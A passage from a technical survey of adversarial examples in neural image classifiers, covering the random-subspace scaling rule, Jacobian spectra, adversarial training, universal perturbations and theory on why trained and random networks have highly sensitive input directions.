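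The ratios also suggest that the boundaries do not bend sharply at the scale of 10r. If they did, random subspaces would reach them much sooner or much later than the rule predicts. The measurements do not strictly confirm Theorem 2, however, because it assumes smooth boundaries. The VGG networks use ReLU units, so their boundaries are flat pieces that meet at creases. No ball fits into the inner side of a crease, so the curvature is infinite by the paper's definition. The networks follow the rule because their boundaries are nearly flat on a coarse scale, which the definition does not capture.

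### A single random direction

The table stops at m/d = 1/100, where the rule predicts a factor of 10. It does not cover a single random direction on ImageNet, the case closest to ordinary noise, where the predicted factor is 388. The normalised ratio could not be extended to that case, because some random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient, which makes the average distance infinite for a linear classifier when m = 1. A test would have to use the median distance, or the share of directions that change the label within a given length.

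For smaller subspaces, Fawzi and colleagues relied on plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space, each spanned by the shortest adversarial step and one random direction. The boundaries in these slices look nearly straight except where two rival classes meet. In one network's slice, the curvature was low enough to satisfy the corollary's condition for m around one thousandth of d. This is a tenth of the smallest m in the table, but on ImageNet it is still about 150 times larger than m = 1, the case of a single direction. Fawzi and colleagues also caution that the curvature of a slice is not the κ in their theorem, because a slice shows only one plane and κ depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

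VGG-F labels the same photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke after random noise, after a semi-random step with m = 10, and after the adversarial step. The random noise is clearly visible, and the semi-random change is much less visible. This fits the rule but is a single example.

### What partial control is worth

The semi-random result matters most for an attacker who controls only part of the input. If the attacker can change only a random 1% of the dimensions, the shortest step that changes the label is only ten times as long as it would be with all dimensions available, because the part of the gradient in those dimensions still has a tenth of the full gradient's length. In a large photograph, a change ten times as large as an invisible one may still be invisible.

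*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that the overlap between a random k-dimensional subspace and the gradient falls more than t below √(k/d) with probability at most 2e^(−t²d/2). On ImageNet with k at 1% of d, the probability of an overlap below 0.08 is less than one in a trillion, so a locally linear network would almost always be vulnerable at 12.5r. A deliberately chosen subspace can be better or worse for the attacker than a random one. For example, no step inside a subspace perpendicular to the gradient brings the image closer to a flat boundary.

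Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. Here d was about 228 times m, so the rule predicts a step of about 15r. The resulting perturbation was imperceptible, and the network labelled the image a pineapple. Because the directions are words rather than random vectors, the theorem does not strictly apply. The example suggests only that it holds approximately for subspaces with similar statistics.

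### Later tests

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the rule differently in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They fixed a maximum perturbation size, drew a new random subspace for each image, and recorded how often an attack restricted to that subspace succeeded. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps along the gradient and brings any perturbation that exceeds the size limit back within it. They ran it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST.

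Smaller subspaces needed larger budgets, as expected. Multiplying each Euclidean budget by √(m/d) made the success curves for different values of m almost identical. The scaling therefore held across whole sets of images and on a newer architecture than VGG. Comparing success rates is a weaker test than comparing distances image by image, because deviations from the rule in opposite directions on different images can cancel out.

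The study also extends the rule to limits on the change to each pixel value. If the attacker may change only a random m of the d values, the factor is d/m instead of √(d/m). An attacker with 1% of the values must therefore change each of them 100 times as much as an attacker with all of them. The worst case under a per-pixel limit depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and a random 1% of the weights holds about 1% of that sum. This agrees with the Euclidean rule, since changing 1% of the values by 100 times as much makes the perturbation 10 times as long. The scaling partly broke down for limits on the sum of the absolute changes.

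Godfrey and colleagues derive the scaling from a linear two-class model and take the close fit as support for the view that local linearity causes adversarial examples. They contrast the scaling with a formula they draw from work by Shafahi and colleagues, who explained adversarial examples by how volume concentrates in high dimensions. For Euclidean budgets, that formula predicts no dependence on the size of the subspace. Godfrey and colleagues don't claim to have refuted it, because it rests on a chain of inequalities and other approximations might change the result.

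The more recent *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied the input dimension by attacking classifiers on the same kinds of images at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels. Adversarial examples became steadily easier to craft as resolution rose. On Food-30 images, the mean squared change per pixel fell 5.6-fold, from 0.000315 to 0.0000566, while the number of pixels in a square image grows 39-fold. The Euclidean length of the perturbation therefore grew about 2.6-fold, even though the change to each pixel shrank. The result shows how the adversarial distance changes with resolution, but not whether the distance in a random direction is √d times as large, as the rule claims.

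### Newer evidence on curvature

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature directly instead of inferring it from slices. At a point on the boundary, they computed the principal curvatures, which describe how sharply the surface bends along each of d − 1 perpendicular directions. They used a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16, both trained on CIFAR-10, and replaced the ReLU units with a smooth alternative because ReLU units create creased boundaries, which have no such curvatures. They also criticise earlier work, including that of Fawzi and colleagues, for using inconsistent formulas without full derivations.

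Boundaries curved noticeably less inside random subspaces than inside subspaces built from adversarial directions. This favours the rule, because a random step mostly meets the flatter directions. Every boundary point examined also had both positive and negative curvatures. A random step along the tangent plane samples all the principal directions about equally, so the boundary's expected departure from that plane depends on the average curvature, in which opposite signs cancel. Theorem 2 instead assumes the sharpest curvature in every direction, so a network can violate its condition by a wide margin and still follow the rule closely. The cancellation is incomplete, however, because the average curvature of ordinarily trained networks tended to be negative near the images.

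These measurements are local, and most come from boundary points close to the image. A single random direction crosses the boundary about √d times further out, where the surface may curve very differently than it does at the nearest point. Paiton and colleagues did not compare the distances in random directions with √(d/m) × r, so their results make the rule plausible for these networks but do not test it.

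They also found that adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, flattens the boundary. A flatter boundary should make the rule more accurate, but only if the noisy inputs stay within the valid range of pixel values, which is 0 to 1. A random step of length √d × r changes each pixel value by about r on average. For the ordinary ResNet-50, adversarial perturbations of length 0.1 cut accuracy from 95% to 51%, so r is typically around 0.1 and the matching random noise changes each value by about 0.1. For the adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 91% to 65% at length 0.5 and to 36% at length 1. Its typical r is therefore between 0.5 and 1, and the matching noise would push a large share of the pixel values outside the valid range. Fawzi and colleagues' definition of distance ignores that range, so for robust networks the rule for a single random direction mostly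 describes inputs that are not valid images.

The direct tests of the √(d/m) rule cover convolutional networks from LeNet to ResNet-50. In these networks, the rule holds well for random subspaces down to about 1% of the input dimensions. Neither these tests nor the curvature measurements include vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

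## Along which input directions are trained networks sensitive?

The √(d/m) rule describes steps in random directions. It does not identify the few directions in which a network reacts strongly or show whether attacks use them. Roth and colleagues studied both questions by treating an attack as a version of the power method, which finds the direction of σ1.

### An attack as a power method

Each round of projected gradient descent, the usual iterative attack, starts with a forward pass that computes the logits of the current perturbed image. The attacker uses these to compute the direction u in logit space in which the attack's loss function rises fastest. A backward pass multiplies u by the transpose of J to get a direction v in image space. The attacker then steps along v and, if the total perturbation is now longer than ε, shortens it to length ε.

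The power method uses the same backward pass but gets u by multiplying the previous v by J. The two procedures agree if the attacker's loss is the distance between the logits of the clean and perturbed images. That distance rises fastest in the direction the logits have already moved, and within one linear region they have moved by JΔ. The forward pass therefore does the multiplication by J.

The iteration can converge quickly, as in the toy network with rows (3, 2, 2) and (2, 3, −2), whose leading direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The cosine between the starting vector (1, 0, 0) and this direction is 0.71, and it rises to 0.993 after one round and 0.999 after two. Each round multiplies the component along a principal direction by the square of its singular value, so the component along the second direction shrinks by a factor of 9/25 relative to the first. The first round removes the component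 that does not affect the logits. Convergence is slower when σ1 and σ2 are close. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training against a one-step attack protects poorly against iterative ones, since one round is often too few to find the leading direction.

Most attacks, however, use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For this loss, u is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. With two classes, u always points along (1, −1) or its opposite, so the backward pass always returns a multiple of the gradient of the margin. In the toy network, this gradient points along the direction of σ2, perpendicular to the direction that the power method finds. How closely the two directions agree in a trained network has to be measured.

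### When adversarial training equals a norm penalty

The form of adversarial training that Roth and colleagues analyse minimises the ordinary loss on each clean image plus λ times the largest attack loss within distance ε of that image. Their Theorem 1 shows that, under certain conditions, this is the same as adding λε times the operator norm of the logit Jacobian at that image to the ordinary loss. For Euclidean lengths, this norm is the Jacobian's largest singular value, σ1.

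The theorem requires ε to be small enough that every point within ε of the image lies in the same linear region. J is then constant, and the logits change by exactly JΔ. The attack's loss must be the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, and its step size must tend to infinity. The previous perturbation then becomes negligible compared with each new step, and the projection leaves a vector of length ε along the newest v. Under these conditions, every update of the attack is an update of the power method, and the largest attack loss is ε times the largest gain.

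The theorem also holds when length is measured by the sum of the absolute entries or by the largest absolute entry. When the change to each pixel is limited and the change in output is measured by Euclidean length, computing the exact operator norm is NP-hard. In that case the theorem equates two procedures, and neither is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

Real training violates all three conditions to some degree. The experiments used the cross-entropy loss and, for Euclidean attacks, an ε of 1.75, the smallest value at which the ordinary network misclassified nearly every perturbed image. The step size matters least, because robustness rose with it at first and then levelled off. Roth and colleagues expect the equivalence to hold approximately as long as the Jacobian changes little within the ball, and they tested this on CIFAR-10.

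### Spectra and attacks on CIFAR-10

Their main network had seven convolutional layers and 93.5% test accuracy. For 200 random test images and adversarially perturbed versions of them, they computed the full Jacobian matrix of the last hidden layer, rather than of the logits, and all its singular values. This Jacobian can have more than ten nonzero singular values, and the final layer determines how much of each direction reaches the logits. The spectra therefore do not give the stable rank of the logit Jacobian, so they do not show where this network lies in the range of 18 to 55 for CIFAR-10's worst-to-average ratio.

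Adversarial perturbations had a high cosine with the leading singular vectors, and the cosine fell steadily for vectors further down the spectrum. This held for every training method, but not with the singular vectors of a random network. The perturbations came from cross-entropy attacks, which need not find the direction of σ1, so the result is evidence that in this network the directions that change the class overlap strongly with those that move the hidden layer most. The overlap with the leading singular vector weakened as the perturbations grew, because the network is less linear further from the image.

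Roth and colleagues found that in the ordinary network, the leading singular value σ1 of the hidden-layer Jacobian became large with distance from a test image, so its value at the image can be far below the local Lipschitz constant around it. In adversarially trained networks, σ1 stayed low around the image, and the linear approximation remained good out to about the ε used in training, even in adversarial directions. The equivalence with a norm penalty is therefore most accurate for networks that have already been adversarially trained.

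### Three ways to reduce the leading singular value

If attacks work through the leading singular values, reducing those values directly should protect a network about as well as adversarial training. Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with two penalties. The data-dependent spectral penalty adds the squared σ1 of the logit Jacobian at each training image to the loss, estimating σ1 with ten rounds of the power method. The global spectral penalty, proposed earlier by Yoshida and Miyato, adds the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices, whose product bounds the spectral norm of the Jacobian at every input. Roth and colleagues tuned both penalties so that they reduced accuracy on clean images about as much as adversarial training does.

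The small network's clean accuracy fell to 83.6% with adversarial training, 84.6% with the data-dependent penalty and 81.5%, a drop of 12 points, with the global penalty. Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty markedly lowered the Jacobian's singular values and gave nearly identical accuracy at every attack strength. They also matched each other on a much larger Wide ResNet, with clean accuracies of 91.8% and 91.3%. The global penalty barely changed the singular values and gave little robustness. Computing the layers' norms with ten power-method iterations instead of one made no difference.

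The global penalty fails because it controls a bound that can be far above the sensitivity at real images. The bound assumes that each layer's most sensitive direction lines up with the next layer's and that every ReLU unit is active. Training can lower the bound without changing what the network does near the data. Roth and colleagues measured the share of ReLU units that stay on or stay off when noise is added to an input. Both successful methods increased this share around test images but had no effect on it around points drawn uniformly from the input space.

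The equal robustness holds for the kind of attack tested, which ran for ten iterations by default, but not necessarily for every perturbation of the same size. Attacks with more iterations reportedly led to the same conclusions.

Roth and colleagues also expect a penalty on the Frobenius norm to protect less well, because the leading singular value, σ1, is only one part of that norm. They mistakenly describe the norm as the sum of all the singular values, when it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Their argument still holds, because both quantities are upper bounds on σ1, but they did not test the claim.

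### Do different images share their sensitive directions?

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a network's sensitive directions are largely the same from image to image. They looked for a single perturbation that changes the predicted class of most images when added to each of them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation does not yet change an image's class, the algorithm adds the shortest further step that does, then shrinks the result to the allowed size.

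Adding a single perturbation to every image changed the predicted class of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. The perturbation for each of the six networks, which ranged from CaffeNet to ResNet-152, was computed from 10,000 training images and changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images changed the predicted class of over 30% of the validation set, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in the sample. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed the predictions of the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images.

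Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain universal perturbations by geometric correlations between different parts of the decision boundary. If the shortest paths to the boundary from different images lie mostly in one low-dimensional subspace, a single vector in that subspace can push many images across. The push must also have the right sign for each image. With two classes and a flat boundary, any vector that moves one class towards the boundary moves the other away from it. With 1,000 classes this matters less, because the perturbation can push almost every image towards the same few labels. GoogLeNet mostly assigned universally perturbed images to a handful of dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

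A network has more than one universal direction. Running the algorithm on the same images in five different orders gave five perturbations with pairwise cosines of at most 0.1. After VGG-F was trained for five more epochs on images with universal perturbations from a pool of ten, a new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76%, down from 94% before retraining.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, made the link to singular vectors explicit. They stacked the Jacobians of a hidden layer at 64 images into one matrix and found the input direction with the largest gain across all 64 images. Storing this matrix can take about 30 terabytes, so they avoided building it by using a generalised power method, which needs only products with the matrix.

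A shared direction is visible in such a matrix. Suppose that each of 64 Jacobians responds to one input direction only, with gain σ. If all 64 directions coincide, one unit vector gets the full gain σ at every image. If they are mutually perpendicular, no unit vector can achieve a root-mean-square gain above σ/√64, an eighth as much. (Khrulkov and Oseledets used other measures of length, with a limit on each pixel, but the same reasoning applies in outline.)

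At the same limit of 10 per pixel, their best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. For VGG-19, 16 images were enough to reach 56%. These rates are lower than those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues but required far fewer images. The size of the gain predicted the fooling rate poorly, as the results for four successive layers of VGG-19 show.

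| VGG-19 layer | Largest gain over the 64 images | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% |
| block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% |

The layer with the smallest gain gave the best attack. Gains at different layers are hard to compare because the layers differ in number of units and activation scale, and later layers may discard a change that looks large at an earlier one. Across whole networks, though, the gains roughly tracked the fooling rates, and ResNet-50 had the lowest of both.

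### Compression concentrates the sensitivity

Compressing a network by removing units or replacing weight matrices with low-rank ones works best when a few rows or singular values dominate each matrix. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that this concentration also creates a few highly sensitive directions, because it lowers a matrix's stable rank and so raises its spectral norm for a given Frobenius norm.

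Their theorem for an h × h matrix W uses three quantities. The k largest singular values make up all but a fraction ε of the sum of the singular values, and the k-th is 1 − β times the largest. The k largest therefore add up to at least k(1 − β)σ1. They also add up to 1 − ε times the total, and the total is at most √h times the Frobenius norm. Combining the two gives

σ1 ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × (Frobenius norm of W).

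The bound rises as k shrinks, but it is only an upper bound, and it becomes uninformative exactly when compression is strong. With h = 400, k = 20, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the factor in front of the Frobenius norm is 1.8, even though σ1 cannot exceed the Frobenius norm. Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower bounds, and they support much of their argument with experiments.

Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, penalising the sum of the weights' singular values while holding the Frobenius norm of the weights fixed. As the penalty grew, the network became easier to compress and its accuracy under attack fell sharply. Adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the leading singular vectors and moved the hidden representation further relative to its length. The loss of robustness also appeared in convolutional networks and transformers,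 including a CLIP model they fine-tuned on captioned photographs, and it persisted under adversarial training.

Their test with universal perturbations separates the effect of the weights' size from that of their structure. Raising the Frobenius norm of the layers made a fully connected network more vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples but not to universal ones. Making the weights more compressible at a fixed norm increased vulnerability to both. A larger norm scales up the response to every direction, whereas compression favours a few directions that are the same for all images because they depend on the weights. This fits the finding that training against universal perturbations narrowed the gap between the largest and the other dominant terms in the weight matrices.

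### How small is the space that attacks use?

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations are low-rank in general. Under a linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that changes the class runs along the margin's gradient, which is a combination of the rows of the logit Jacobian. For k classes, these rows span at most k dimensions. Each gradient in an iterative attack also lies in a space of at most k dimensions, because it is a combination of the Jacobian's rows at the current point.

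The argument is looser for a whole attack. J changes when the perturbed image enters a new linear region, so the gradients from ten steps on an ImageNet network can span up to 10,000 dimensions, compared with 1,000 for one step. This is still a small fraction of the 150,528 input dimensions. An attack that limits the change to each pixel usually steps along the signs of the gradient, and a vector of signs generally lies outside the row space of J. Each k-dimensional space is also specific to one image, so the argument does not show that different images share the same space.

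The experiment in the same paper seems to measure something else. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images and computed how much the singular values changed across colour channels, which suggests that they treated each channel as a matrix of pixels. About 70% of the relative changes were near zero on ImageNet. A perturbation that forms a simple pattern, such as stripes, can have this property whatever the rank of the network's Jacobian. Liu and colleagues also sped up attacks on networks with hidden weights by searching only a small subspace learned from a different network and different data, which is better evidence for shared directions.

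Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use a matrix that ignores shifts common to all the logits, such as the one along the toy network's leading direction. For a small perturbation Δ, half of ΔᵀF(x)Δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after the change, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a softmax classifier,

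F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the logit Jacobian and p the vector of probabilities. The leading eigenvector of F is the direction that changes the predicted distribution fastest. In the toy network it is the direction of σ2, which changes the margin fastest. The matrix F has d rows and columns, but its rank is at most k, so Zhang and colleagues can find the largest eigenvalue without building it.

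They propose the spectral norm of F as a measure of robustness and take a small value, which follows from a confident prediction, as a sign of a stable region. But because the softmax saturates, the norm can be small even near a decision boundary. In the earlier example with a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 20, the spectral norm of F is about 0.018 at the image and 100 at the boundary, half a unit away. The leading eigenvector still points towards the boundary, so F remains useful for finding the direction even when its norm is misleading. Their upper bound, max p(1 − p) times the squared spectral norm of J, also needs a factor of 2, because with two equally likely classes and a Jacobian that moves the logits in opposite directions, the norm of F is twice the stated bound.

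Zhang and colleagues also rank architectures by multiplying bounds on their layers. From least to most robust, the order is DenseNet-121, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and they report that their experiments largely agree with it. There is reason for caution about this ranking, because Roth and colleagues found that lowering the layers' norms with the global penalty barely changed the Jacobian at real images.

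### Weak directions inside vision-language models

The results so far link vulnerability to large singular values, but Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, link it to the smallest ones. They attacked three models that answer questions about images, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. For the weight matrices of individual layers, they measured how much of the squared length of the incoming representation lay along the ten right singular vectors with the smallest singular values, and how much lay along the ten with the largest.

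An attack that pushes the internal representations away from their clean values, without targeting particular directions, moved them towards the bottom ten directions in some feed-forward layers. Alignment with the top ten stayed the same or fell. Attention layers did not show this trend. Ramanaik and colleagues then built an attack that targets the bottom directions and scored the models' descriptions of 100 ImageNet images per setting. Compared with the strongest existing attack, it lowered a measure of similarity in meaning to the clean description by a further 8% to 20% for Qwen2.5-VL, up to 7% for LLaVA-1.5 and less than 1% for Gemma 3. Steering towards the top directions instead did only minor damage on Qwen2.5-VL.

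This can be compatible with the results for input Jacobians, because Ramanaik and colleagues measured where the attacked representation ends up, whereas Roth and colleagues measured the direction of the perturbation. For example, a layer that multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.001 turns a clean representation (1, 0) into (10, 0). If an attack moves the representation to (0, 1), which lies entirely along the layer's bottom singular vector, the output is (0, 0.001), and nearly all the information is lost. The output has still changed by a vector of length about 10, almost entirely because the clean signal in the top direction has disappeared. To move the representation this far with a change of at most 0.005 per pixel, the earlier layers must also amplify some input directions strongly.

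The study shows that limiting a layer's largest singular values may not be enough, because an attack can also do harm by moving a signal into directions that the layer suppresses. It is less clear how strongly the damage depends on the number of these weak directions. Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the larger effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest proportion of near-zero singular values. But by their own counts, LLaVA-1.5 had a larger share of layers with a smallest singular value below 0.001 (28% of the layers examined, compared with 25% in Qwen2.5-VL and 12% in Gemma 3).

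## Why do networks end up with a few highly sensitive directions?

A network has few sensitive directions because it has far fewer logits than inputs. It is harder to explain why the gain along them is so high that a tiny step reaches the decision boundary. Researchers have looked for the cause in the network's random initial weights, the solutions that gradient descent converges to, and the data.

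Most of the theory covers two-class networks with a single output f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class. Such a network has one sensitive direction at each input, the gradient of f, and its worst-to-average ratio is always √d. The distance to the boundary can still vary relative to the length of the input. The theorems usually set this length to √d so that a typical coordinate has size 1. At best, the boundary lies at a distance of order √d, and √d is about 388 for an ImageNet-sized input. If it lies at distance 1 for an input of that size, an attacker can cross it by changing each coordinate by about 0.3% of its typical size.

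### Random weights before training

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√N) × (a1ψ(w1·x) + ... + aNψ(wN·x)).

Here N is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. Each weight vector w has d independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, and each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

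The input to a hidden unit, w·x, is a sum of d independent terms. Their variances add up to 1 because x has squared length d, so each unit receives a standard Gaussian input. ReLU units output zero for the half of these inputs that are negative, so a unit's squared output averages 1/2. The random signs make the products of different units' outputs average to zero, so f(x)² also averages 1/2. The gradient is 1/√N times the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are switched on. Each weight vector has length about 1 and half of the units are on, so the gradient's squared length is also about 1/2.

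The output and the gradient both have a size of about 0.7, regardless of d and N. If f were linear, a step of length about 1 along the gradient would therefore typically bring the output to zero. A random step of length 1 changes the output by only about 0.7/√d, or 0.002 for an ImageNet-sized input.

The rest of the proof shows that f is close enough to linear. For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues bound the second derivatives, which determine how fast the gradient can change. Along any one direction, the contributions of the N units have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a curvature of order 1/d. The curvature in the most curved direction is larger by a factor of about √d, so it is of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. Over a step of length 1, the gradient therefore changes by roughly 1/√d, a small fraction of its length. ReLU units have no second derivative at their kink,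 so the proof instead counts how many units switch on or off. A unit switches during a step of length 1 only if the unit's input was already close to zero. For an ImageNet-sized network input, the probability of this is at most about 1.3%.

For ReLU networks, the theorem holds when the width N is above order d log²d and below roughly exp(d^0.24). Earlier work by Daniely and Schacham covered widths much smaller than d, so widths close to d remained open.

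Bubeck and colleagues note that the gradient step could be replaced by a step along the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ, which is the same for every input. This works because, by the formulas above, the gradient at any input contains about half the terms of that sum, so the two vectors have a cosine of about 0.7. By the same reasoning, the gradients at two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.5. Even a random network therefore has sensitive directions shared across inputs, like those behind universal perturbations in trained networks.

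Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. For each random input, they searched for the smallest multiple η of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, and d and N both above 50, the search succeeded for all 10,000 inputs. The required η and the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant as d and N grew. Deeper networks behaved the same way but needed larger d and N before the search succeeded for every input. The cap of 20 allows large steps when d is small. With a gradient of length 0.7, a step can reach 14, about twice the length of an input with d = 50. The constant average η is therefore better evidence than the success rate.

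Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. The earlier limits left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust, an important case because infinitely wide random networks are Gaussian processes, a standard theoretical model. Montanari and Wu proved that extremely wide networks are also vulnerable. As d and N grow, a gradient step that is vanishingly short relative to the input flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1. The theorem covers any non-constant activation that is continuous and whose derivative is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

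The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as f. Montanari and Wu handle this by noting that the pattern of active units depends only on the part of each weight vector that lies along x. The part perpendicular to x is independent of that pattern, so they can treat it as freshly drawn. This split also shows that the gradient is almost entirely Gaussian noise perpendicular to x, with a component along x smaller by a factor of order √d. Before training, then, the sensitive direction is unrelated to the image's content.

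The result depends on the scale of the input. Montanari and Wu give the example of the activation max(0, t − 1) with inputs much shorter than √d. Nearly all units then receive inputs well below 1 and stay off, so a small perturbation doesn't change the output. Montanari and Wu also prove a version of the result for fully connected networks with more layers, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) covers random convolutional networks.

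### Does a larger image make a network more fragile?

For a linear model with standard initial weights, the worst-case damage from changing each pixel by a fixed amount grows like √d, where d is the input dimension. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks. The Euclidean length of each logit's gradient does not depend on d, so a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length can do the same damage at every image size.

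The architecture makes almost no difference to the size of the gradient at initialisation. The gradient of a logit is a sum over all paths from a pixel to that logit. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, so a network with more paths has proportionally smaller weights along them, and the two effects cancel exactly. The proof assumes that ReLU units switch off half of their inputs independently of the weights, and it does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Layers that average neighbouring pixels do reduce the gradient. Starting with smaller weights would also reduce it, but the signal would then fade on its way through a deep network.

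Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries still grew in proportion to √d. The networks also became more vulnerable as the images got larger, although their accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size. Adversarial training weakened the growth, and strong adversarial training removed it.

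Copying pixels does not make the task harder. At 256 pixels per side, each original pixel appears 64 times. A network could average each block of 64 copies and apply the original classifier to the result. Changing every pixel by at most ε changes the averages by at most ε, so this network is as robust per pixel as the original, and its decision boundary is eight times further away in Euclidean distance. The extra vulnerability in the experiment therefore came from the trained networks, not the larger images.

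Some researchers do attribute this sensitivity to the data. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and a classifier splits the sphere into two equal halves, its boundary is furthest from typical points when it is a flat cut through the centre. Even then, half of all points lie within about 0.67 of the boundary. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) extends such arguments to images drawn from certain generative models. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that these arguments assume the data fill the input space fairly evenly, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images become more strongly correlated as the resolution rises, so higher resolution should help a classifier. Montanari and Wu add that the sphere argument explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them.

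Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, the gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on test images. This gap grew with √d too. They suggest that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation.

### Directions that the data never use

Part of a network can stay at its initial values throughout training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies training data that lie in a linear subspace of the input space, leaving ℓ of the d dimensions unused. For example, the CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side have 196,608 values but vary in only 3,072 dimensions, so 98% are unused.

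Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weight vectors of the first layer. The training inputs have no component in the unused dimensions, so the weights there never change. At an input in the data subspace, the part of the gradient that points into the unused dimensions therefore keeps a typical length of

√(share of units switched on × ℓ/d).

With half of the units on and 98% of the dimensions unused, this is 0.70, almost the same as for an untrained network. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least this value divided by √2, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as ℓ grows.

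A large gradient does not guarantee a nearby boundary, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that changes the class. Its length is at most

8√2 × |f(x)| × √(d/ℓ) ÷ (share of units that are on and push towards the other class).

The same direction works for many inputs. The theorem proves that the mechanism exists, but its bound is far too loose to predict the distances measured on real networks. With |f(x)| = 1, half of the dimensions unused and a quarter of the units pushing the other way, the bound is 64, compared with an input length of 388 for an ImageNet-sized image. The theorem also requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units, which limits the network in this example to about 110 units.

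Melamed and colleagues show that real images nearly satisfy the assumption. On CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal directions account for 95% of the variance, and on MNIST 153 of 784 do. But the other directions hold the remaining 5%, so the weights in those directions do receive some training. The theorems also assume that only the first layer is trained. In a convolutional network, the same weights act on many patches of the image, so the argument carries over only loosely to the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained.

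A perturbation in an unused dimension moves the image away from the training images of every class, so no pattern in the data can justify the network's response. This account also suggests penalising the squared weights as a remedy. The penalty shrinks the weights at every step, and in the unused dimensions the training data do not counteract the shrinkage. Melamed and colleagues found that such a penalty, or smaller initial weights, made the network more robust in these directions.

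### What gradient descent converges to

The leftover weights matter less if training continues for long enough. A theorem due to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky covers ReLU networks whose output scales as a power of their weights, including networks with one hidden layer, when they are trained on the usual classification losses by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). Once the loss is small enough for every training example to be on the correct side, the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights while giving every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. In such a solution, each first-layer weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component in the unused dimensions.

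For a linear classifier, this problem is the same as maximising the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which tends to make the classifier robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that the two problems are not equivalent for networks with one hidden layer.

One example has d training inputs, half in each class. Each input has a single nonzero coordinate, equal to √d, in a different position from the others. One network that classifies them has a hidden unit for each input x, with weight vector 2x/d and bias −1. Each unit receives 2 − 1 = 1 on its own input and −1 on every other, so only one unit is on for each input. A perturbation shorter than √d/2 cannot switch any unit on or off, so the decision boundary is at least √d/2 from every training input, or at least 14 for MNIST's d = 784.

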